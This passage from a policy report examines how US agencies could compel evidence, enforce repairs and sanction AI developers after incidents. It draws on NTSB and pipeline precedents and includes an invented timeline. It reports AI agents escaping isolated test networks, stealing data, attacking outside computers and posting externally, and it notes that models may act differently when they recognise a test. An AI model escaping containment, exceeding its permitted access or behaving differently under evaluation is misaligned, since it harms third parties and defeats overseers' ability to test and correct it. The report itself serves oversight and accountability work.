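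A developer would have only a weak argument under *NIFLA* if an agency wanted just its existing logs. Handing over a transcript wouldn't express a view, and the developer wouldn't have to tell the public anything. A written answer saying when an alert went off is also purely factual, and agencies have demanded facts of that kind since well before *Morton Salt*.

An order to publish a statement about whether the model had "deceived" its developer or was "misaligned" would be riskier, because researchers disagree about both words. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Anthropic could both sue, ruled that a California law probably violated the Constitution by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court treated those reports as opinions on controversial subjects.

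The government can avoid most of the problem by having the investigators write the conclusions under their own names. The company would supply facts and could attach a reply, but it wouldn't have to endorse their conclusions.

### Lawyers, staff and users

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that it covered questionnaires a drug company's lawyers had sent to managers about possible bribes. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, though. If an engineer dismissed an alert and told the company's lawyers about it, the privilege would cover that conversation, but it wouldn't entitle her to refuse to say whether she dismissed the alert.

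Companies sometimes try to extend the protection by having lawyers hire the technical investigators, but this doesn't always work. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers oversaw a report by the security firm Mandiant. A federal court made the bank give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit. A developer that routinely investigates every escape would have the same difficulty protecting its reports.

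A directive should let a company withhold genuine legal advice but require it to list what it withholds. Investigators shouldn't press for the withheld documents, because the company has a good reason to refuse. In most federal courts, including those in California, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government loses the privilege against everyone else.

If an employee refuses to answer for fear of self-incrimination, an agency can compel an answer by granting immunity with the Attorney General's approval. Prosecutors then can't use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against that employee, and they may not want to give up a possible case to help engineers understand a model.

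Threatening employees with dismissal could also spoil a prosecution. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation of interest-rate manipulation to Deutsche Bank. A trader had spoken to the bank's lawyers because he would otherwise have lost his job, and the judge treated his statements as compelled by the government. A directive that made developers fire engineers who refused to answer questions could lead a court to the same finding. Voluntary interviews, with the employee's own lawyer present if the employee wants one, are safer and will probably produce more candid answers.

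Congress has barred the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in civil damages suits, which gives aviation investigators an advantage that a President can't copy. A directive could tell agencies not to use interviews to punish honest mistakes, but it couldn't stop Hugging Face or anyone else from using those interviews in court.

The private data in an incident's logs depends on where the incident happened. Logs from an internal test like July's may contain few customer conversations, but they can include data the agents stole. If an agent misbehaves while working for the public, its transcript may hold a user's medical questions or bank details. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store messages for the public may give the contents to the government, which usually needs a warrant. Courts haven't settled how far the Act covers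 conversations with an AI model.

Investigators can learn most of what they need without names and account details. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. An incident inquiry would normally need far fewer. If investigators had to read one user's words in full, officials could ask the user for permission or apply for a warrant.

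### Once the government has the records

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. Violators face up to one year in prison and must lose their jobs. The Act might not cover an outside investigator, so the agency should add a confidentiality agreement with its own penalties.

A President probably can't authorise disclosure just by ordering it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), an executive order required government contractors, including the carmaker, to report on their hiring of women and minorities. Labor Department regulations allowed officials to release these reports. The Supreme Court held that the regulations didn't provide the legal authority the Trade Secrets Act requires, because Congress had not delegated the power to make them. Chrysler could challenge the release under the Administrative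 Procedure Act, though it couldn't sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but one of its exemptions covers confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when a company normally keeps the information private and the government has promised to keep it private. Logs of internal tests would easily qualify. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify a company and hear its objections before releasing information the company has marked as confidential.

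The main risk for the public is therefore too much secrecy. A reporter who asked the Commerce Department for the July transcripts would probably get very little. The investigators' report is the best chance of disclosure, so the directive should require the agency to publish it by a fixed date.

Keeping the evidence at the company reduces the legal risk further. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data belonging to private researchers wasn't subject to a Freedom of Information request merely because the government had funded their work. If investigators read the logs in the developer's offices and the agency never takes a copy, there is usually no agency record to request. But officials would then depend on the developer to keep the evidence safe, so they should at least hold a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change.

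### What changes when the company consents

A contract can settle many of these disputes in advance. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts, then objected when investigators did so without a warrant. The Supreme Court reasoned that he had given up that claim to privacy to get the government's business. The Court later vacated the judgment for other reasons, but the reasoning is still useful to an agency whose contract has a forensic access clause.

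Consent would also help the government answer property claims. A developer that agreed to share trade secrets with a named investigator in return for a contract would be in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. It could also agree to rerun its models and search its training data, which no subpoena could clearly require. The contract should set out these tasks in detail, because a promise of "reasonable cooperation" would let the company dispute each one after the incident.

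The company can give up only its own rights. It can't waive an engineer's protection against self-incrimination or consent to a search of data that the law requires it to protect for its users. The government is also limited in what it can demand through the contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required health groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive federal money for fighting HIV. An AI contract could require a supplier to open its logs, but probably not to declare support for the administration's AI policy.

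The terms below assume that an agency has a statute or contract behind its demand.

| Kind of access | What it reveals | Strongest objection | Term that best meets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts and security logs | What the agents did and which alerts staff saw | The demand is too broad | Name the incident, systems and dates; allow a hearing before any penalty |
| Internal messages about the incident | What managers knew and decided | Attorney-client privilege | Withhold legal advice but list each withheld document |
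| Staff interviews | Why people made their choices | Self-incrimination | Voluntary private interviews, with a personal lawyer if wanted |
| Entry to offices and servers | Whether the records are complete | Unlawful search, or a taking of property | A short visit led by officials with a warrant |
| Running the model | Whether it would act the same way again | No clear legal power, and a risk of another escape | Advance consent by contract; supervised tests on an isolated network |
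| Searches of training data | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Loss of trade secrets | Search on company computers; publish results but not the data |
| Retraining without some of the data | Which data contributed to the behaviour | Cost, and no clear legal power | Advance consent; a smaller model or a late stage of training, with a fixed budget |
| Users' conversations | How real users' requests shaped events | Privacy | Remove identities; get permission or a warrant for anything more |

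## How could follow-up investigations and repairs be enforced?

A federal agency could enforce follow-up investigations and repairs mainly through contracts. If a developer broke a promise to repair its faults and let outsiders test the repairs, it could lose payments, the contract and, in serious cases, all new federal business. A court could order a developer with no federal contracts to hand over information, but an agency would have to prove that the developer had broken an existing law before making it fix anything. The President can't create new fines or crimes by directive.

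### Answering, repairing and testing

After an investigation, a company may still have to answer questions the investigators left open, repair the faults they found, and let someone test the repairs. A directive should treat these as separate duties, because a company can do one and neglect the others. After the July breach, one open question was whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. An obvious repair was to stop supposedly isolated agents from reaching one another. Outsiders could test that repair by putting new agents on the network and checking whether any made contact with one another.

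The Keystone oil pipeline shows what can happen when nobody tests a repair properly. In October 2019 the pipe split along a welded seam in North Dakota and spilled about 4,500 barrels. The operator brought in an outside investigator and changed its inspections to look for cracks along the seam. In April 2025 the pipe split along the seam elsewhere in the state and spilled about 3,500 barrels. The *Failure Investigation Report* (2026) from PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety agency, describes an estimate that the second crack was already 30 to 50% of the way through the pipe wall in 2020. Two of the new inspections missed it that year, though they should have found a crack that deep.

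PHMSA notes that the operator could have checked its crack programme with a high-pressure water test but didn't. The 2019 investigation also hadn't examined whether hydrogen was making the steel brittle. The 2025 spill cost about $53 million.

A repaired network is fairly simple to test because the old escape route is either open or closed, but testing a repaired model takes many runs. If a developer retrains a model that attacked outside computers, and the new version attacks in none of 20 reruns, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without an attack, and even those would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

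### What should reopen an investigation?

A directive could list four events that allow a second investigation:

- the same control fails again, even if the new incident causes less harm;
- new evidence contradicts an important finding or shows that the incident was larger than investigators thought;
- the company misses a deadline for a repair or an answer;
- the repairs fail their test.

Of these, new evidence is the most likely in the first few months. Anthropic found a fourth incident after announcing three, and Reuters revealed the posts by OpenAI's agents on a German website after the July inquiry's dates had been set. Under a fixed rule, either discovery could have extended an inquiry without another invitation from the company.

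Companies would reasonably worry about investigations that never end, so the official who reopens a case should name the question, set a time limit and give written reasons. A different team should usually do the work, with access to the first team's evidence. The outside firm that studied the 2019 pipeline rupture ruled out damage during transport because the laboratory hadn't found the telltale marks on the metal. A different firm found those marks on the pipe that failed in 2025. Each firm may have been right about the pipe it examined, but the second was under no pressure to defend the first one's conclusion.

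### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel evidence but can't make anyone act on its findings. It says in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) that it has no authority to regulate transport or start enforcement action. It issues recommendations, tracks the replies and eventually closes each case as acceptable or unacceptable.

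The NTSB closes most of its recommendations as acceptable. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90%. The *Safety Recommendations* page on the board's website gives lower counts of 67 and nine, or 88%. The long-run rate is a little lower. It stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), and in 2019 the NTSB still put the average above 80%.

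But the 2025 rates leave out recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years. At the end of 2025, the board considered the responses of federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard to 197 open recommendations unacceptable. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that over 25 years nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the aviation regulator had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced after a later crash.

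Public pressure doesn't always get recommendations carried out quickly. In January 2026 the NTSB issued 50 recommendations on the collision near Washington that had killed 67 people a year earlier. Six months later, its chairwoman was still publicly insisting that the recipients carry out all of them (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

Federal regulators can also make some of the board's recommendations binding on a whole industry, an advantage that an AI investigator would lack. Of the 79 recommendations the board closed as acceptable in the year to September 2025, 44 had gone to federal bodies and only ten to private companies. The aviation regulator, for example, can often turn a recommendation it accepts into a rule that every airline must follow. No agency has that power over frontier developers, so most recommendations after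 an AI incident would go to the company that had the incident, and its competitors could ignore them.

### Orders that a company has to follow

PHMSA has much more power. Under federal pipeline law it can order an operator to correct a hazardous pipeline, and it can do so before holding a hearing if waiting would risk serious harm. It issued such an order three days after the April 2025 rupture. South Bow's *Incident response*, a page by the pipeline's operator, lists the main requirements:

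- keep the damaged section shut until PHMSA authorises a restart;
- run the pipeline at lower pressure afterwards;
- review earlier inspection results;
- have the failed pipe tested and its root cause analysed;
- carry out a plan of remedial work.

South Bow hired one outside firm to test the metal and another to find the root cause. PHMSA staff watched the laboratory work, reviewed the repair and restart plans, and sent inspectors to observe the repairs. Oil was flowing again at reduced pressure eight days after the rupture. The root-cause report followed in September 2025, and PHMSA finished its own report in March 2026. The company could therefore restart before the investigation ended, but it had to operate more cautiously until it understood the failure.

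Even this model has weaknesses. The operator picks the investigator, as OpenAI did after the July breach. TransCanada's *Keystone Pipeline Corrective Action Order August 2011 Monthly Report* (2011) shows that PHMSA had also ordered a root-cause analysis with an independent expert on the same pipeline in 2011. Ten years later GAO, Congress's auditor, found that Keystone's spills had become more severe in recent years. PHMSA says the 2025 root-cause analysis left open why unused pipe from the original stock was less tough than pipe that had carried oil for 15 years.

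Going to court can take much longer than issuing an order. The operator of the Keystone pipeline finished cleaning up a 2022 spill in Kansas in February 2024, but the consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, dates from July 2026. The companies still denied the government's allegations in the decree, according to EPA (2026).

### What a directive could copy

A directive could copy most of the NTSB's follow-up system. It could tell an agency to publish every recommendation, ask the developer for a written answer within 90 days, and keep a public list showing which repairs outsiders had tested. If a recommendation concerned the government's own conduct, such as how it buys or tests models, the President could order the responsible agency to comply.

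The directive couldn't copy PHMSA's power to shut a system down or order repairs, because that power comes from a statute. Agencies could instead write similar duties into contracts. The supplier would agree to commission an independent analysis, submit a repair plan, limit risky testing until the agency accepted the plan, and let a second team check the work. A later President could revoke the directive, but the duties would remain in contracts already signed unless an agency agreed to drop them.

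### The sanctions that already exist

| Sanction | Who decides | Usual time | What the company can contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld payment | The agency's contracting officer | Days after a missed deadline | The amount, before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Contract termination | The contracting officer | Often at least ten days' notice to fix the breach | Whether it broke the contract |
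| Suspension from new federal work | A senior agency official | Immediate; normally lasts up to 12 months without legal proceedings | The evidence, in a reply within 30 days, then in federal court |
| Debarment from new federal work | The same official | Months to decide; normally lasts up to three years | The evidence and the need for a ban, then the decision in federal court |
| False Claims Act case | A court, after the Justice Department or a whistleblower sues | Often years | The whole case, before a jury and on appeal |
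| Enforcement of a subpoena | A federal district judge | Weeks or months, longer with an appeal | The agency's authority, relevance and the burden of complying |
| Contempt | The judge whose order the company disobeyed | Days or weeks after the refusal | Whether it disobeyed, and whether it was able to comply |
| Publishing the refusal | The agency | Days | Accuracy and the release of secrets, though courts rarely step in beforehand |

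Withholding payment is the quickest of these options that directly costs the company money, but it works only if the agency still owes some. An agency that pays for a year's access in advance has nothing to withhold. The contract should therefore make part of the price payable only after the repairs pass their test. It could also charge the company a fixed sum for each day of delay, as long as the sum is a reasonable forecast of the agency's loss and not a punishment.

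If an agency terminates a contract and a judge later decides that the supplier hadn't broken it, the government normally has to treat the termination as one for its own convenience and pay the supplier for work done and some of the costs of stopping. A clear clause with dates and a defined test makes that outcome less likely.

Suspension and debarment apply across the executive branch, but their legal purpose is to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, not to punish them. A wilful breach of a contract can justify debarment, but refusing an investigation that the company never promised to accept probably can't. Existing contracts normally continue, and an agency head can still give the company new work if there is a compelling reason.

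The official can also lift a ban in return for reforms. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It ended the ban in March 2014 under a five-year agreement that included yearly reviews by an independent auditor. An AI developer could similarly agree to repeated tests of its repairs in return for having a ban lifted.

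A developer that knowingly certified a repair it hadn't made could be sued under the False Claims Act. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes. Damages can reach three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim.

The lie must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying when it actually knows about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter to it. An agency that wants to rely on repair certificates therefore has to withhold at least part of its payment when it learns that one is wrong.

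Once a judge has ordered a company to hand over records, contempt fines can rise quickly. In early 2023, Twitter missed a court deadline to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. The judge fined it $50,000 for the first day and doubled the fine each day. Twitter complied within three days and owed $350,000. Ten days would have cost it about $51 million. But a judge can use contempt only to enforce an order that the law supports, so contempt would force a company to hand over logs much more readily than it would force a repair.

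Publishing a company's refusal is the only sanction on the list that needs no judge and works against a company without a government contract. Its effect depends on how much the company's customers and investors care. Business customers might ask for an explanation, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who would want one too. A company that already has a poor reputation, or very loyal customers, might accept a few days of bad headlines.

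### Why the President can't add a fine

Only Congress can create a federal crime or authorise a civil penalty. The President can use an executive order to direct agencies to use the penalties they already have, but a penalty of $1 million for each day without a repair would have no legal effect unless a statute allowed it.

A directive also couldn't give members of the public a right to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Congress, not an agency, must create private rights to sue. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't use a directive to sue OpenAI for failing to repair its network, though it could still bring any claims it has under ordinary law.

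Even where a statute allows a penalty, an agency may need a jury trial to impose it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried a fraud case against George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, before one of its own judges and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which protects jury trials in many civil cases, because the claim closely resembled ordinary fraud and the fine was meant to punish.

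In June 2026, the Court limited the effect of that decision. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over customers' location data, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). The companies paid and challenged the fines in the appeals courts instead of waiting for the Justice Department to sue for the money, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026).

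The Court upheld the FCC's process by eight votes to one. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices treated the orders as statements of the agency's views that created no immediate duty to pay. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* says the Court relied partly on the companies' statutory right to a jury before the government could enforce a penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the ruling a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*.

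An agency with penalty powers can announce a fine first and prove its case to a jury later, if its statute works like the FCC's. This matters less for AI incidents, because the most useful sanctions aren't fines of this kind. An agency that withholds payment is applying a contract, and one that debars a supplier is choosing whom to buy from. A developer might argue that either is a disguised punishment, and its argument would be stronger if officials boasted about punishing the company.

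### How a company would fight the scheme

A developer that wanted to sell to the government without accepting the clause could file a bid protest with GAO, arguing that the clause went beyond what the agency needed. GAO decides within 100 days, and the agency usually can't award the contract in the meantime. The developer would have to file before the deadline for bids. If it bid without objecting, it would probably lose the chance to make that argument later.

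A developer could also ask a federal district court to block the agency from applying the directive at all. Contractors and states did this within months of President Biden's vaccine order. The developer would argue that the clause had too little to do with economical purchasing, or that the agency had in effect made a rule without public comment. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction normally protects only the parties that sued, so one developer's victory might not help the rest. The Court left open whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

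A company could wait for officials to act and then contest the subpoena, termination or debarment. It would then have a concrete case, but it would have to risk the sanction first. A company that had publicly criticised officials would probably claim retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully in California over the Pentagon's boycott.

### An invented timeline

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, sells a model to a federal agency for $5 million a month. The contract lets the agency withhold $1 million a month while a repair is late or has failed its test. The dates and results below are also invented.

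| Date in 2027 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | An agent escapes a test network through a software server and enters a payroll company's computers. Larkfield stops deleting logs. |
| 4 March | Larkfield reports the escape to the agency. |
| 11 March | Investigators from the approved list start work. |
| 31 March | Their early report finds that the server was open to the internet and that night-time alerts went to an inbox nobody read. |
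| 30 April | Larkfield submits a repair plan. The agency accepts it after the investigators comment. |
| 30 June | A senior Larkfield executive certifies that the repairs are complete. |
| 31 July | The full report leaves one question open, whether training had rewarded earlier escapes. Larkfield has 60 days to answer it. |
| 1 September | A second team tests the repairs. |

The second team tries the original escape route and four similar ones. The original route is closed, but one of the others works. The team also sets off 20 alerts at random hours. Seventeen reach a member of staff within 15 minutes, although the repair plan promised that all of them would.

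The agency holds back $1 million from the September payment and gives Larkfield ten days to present a credible fix. Larkfield can appeal, but under the usual terms it has to keep supplying the model while the dispute continues. The team returns in October. If the repairs fail again, the official can reopen the investigation and the agency can end the contract.

If the executive who signed the 30 June certificate honestly believed the engineers who told her that everything was finished, she made a mistake and the False Claims Act doesn't apply. If an engineer had warned her about the open route and she signed anyway, the Justice Department has some basis for a case. The contract should require Larkfield to keep the test results and internal messages behind the certificate, so that someone can tell which happened.

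### The same incident without a contract

Now suppose Larkfield sells only to the public. On 4 March it has no contractual duty to report, though state law may require it to if the escape meets the state's definition. On 11 March the investigators have no right to enter. The Commerce Department might still demand the logs under the Defense Production Act, or the FTC might demand them in a consumer-protection inquiry, so officials could have most of the facts by the summer.

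The timeline fails on 30 April, when the repair plan is due, because the agent's escape alone doesn't let either agency order Larkfield to write one. The FTC would have to settle or win a case against Larkfield, and the Commerce Department would have to use a delayed export as leverage. Otherwise, outsiders can run tests on 1 September only if Larkfield invites them. The agency can publish what it knows and say that Larkfield has declined a test, which may be enough to persuade a company that wants cautious business customers.

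### Would an agency cut off a supplier it needs?

An agency that relies on one model for its work will hesitate to end the contract over a failed repair, and the developer will know this. Ending the contract would immediately take the model away from the staff who use it, while an untested repair might never cause harm. Officials could easily keep accepting promises and extending the deadline.

Agencies sometimes punish suppliers they depend on. In July 2003 the US Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during a rocket competition. Boeing was one of only two companies that could launch the Air Force's large satellites, but the Air Force took seven launches away from it and suspended three of its units from new contracts for about 20 months. This was possible because Lockheed Martin could take over the launches.

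With AI, agencies should arrange the replacement before an incident. A directive could require each agency to keep a second developer's model ready for important work and to test the switch once a year. This would cost money, and the second model would do some tasks worse because models aren't interchangeable. But without a replacement ready, an agency couldn't credibly threaten to terminate a developer's contract.

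Agencies also need sanctions that hurt the supplier more than the agency. Until the repairs pass testing, an agency could withhold part of the payment, place no new orders, or keep the model off sensitive systems. The directive could let an official outside the office that uses the model decide whether to impose these sanctions, and require a decision within 30 days of a failed test. Officials could still excuse a supplier they needed, but the directive could make the agency publish its reasons whenever it took no action. Each time an agency paid in full despite a failed test, it would weaken a later false-claims case, because the developer could argue that the repairs had never mattered to the government.
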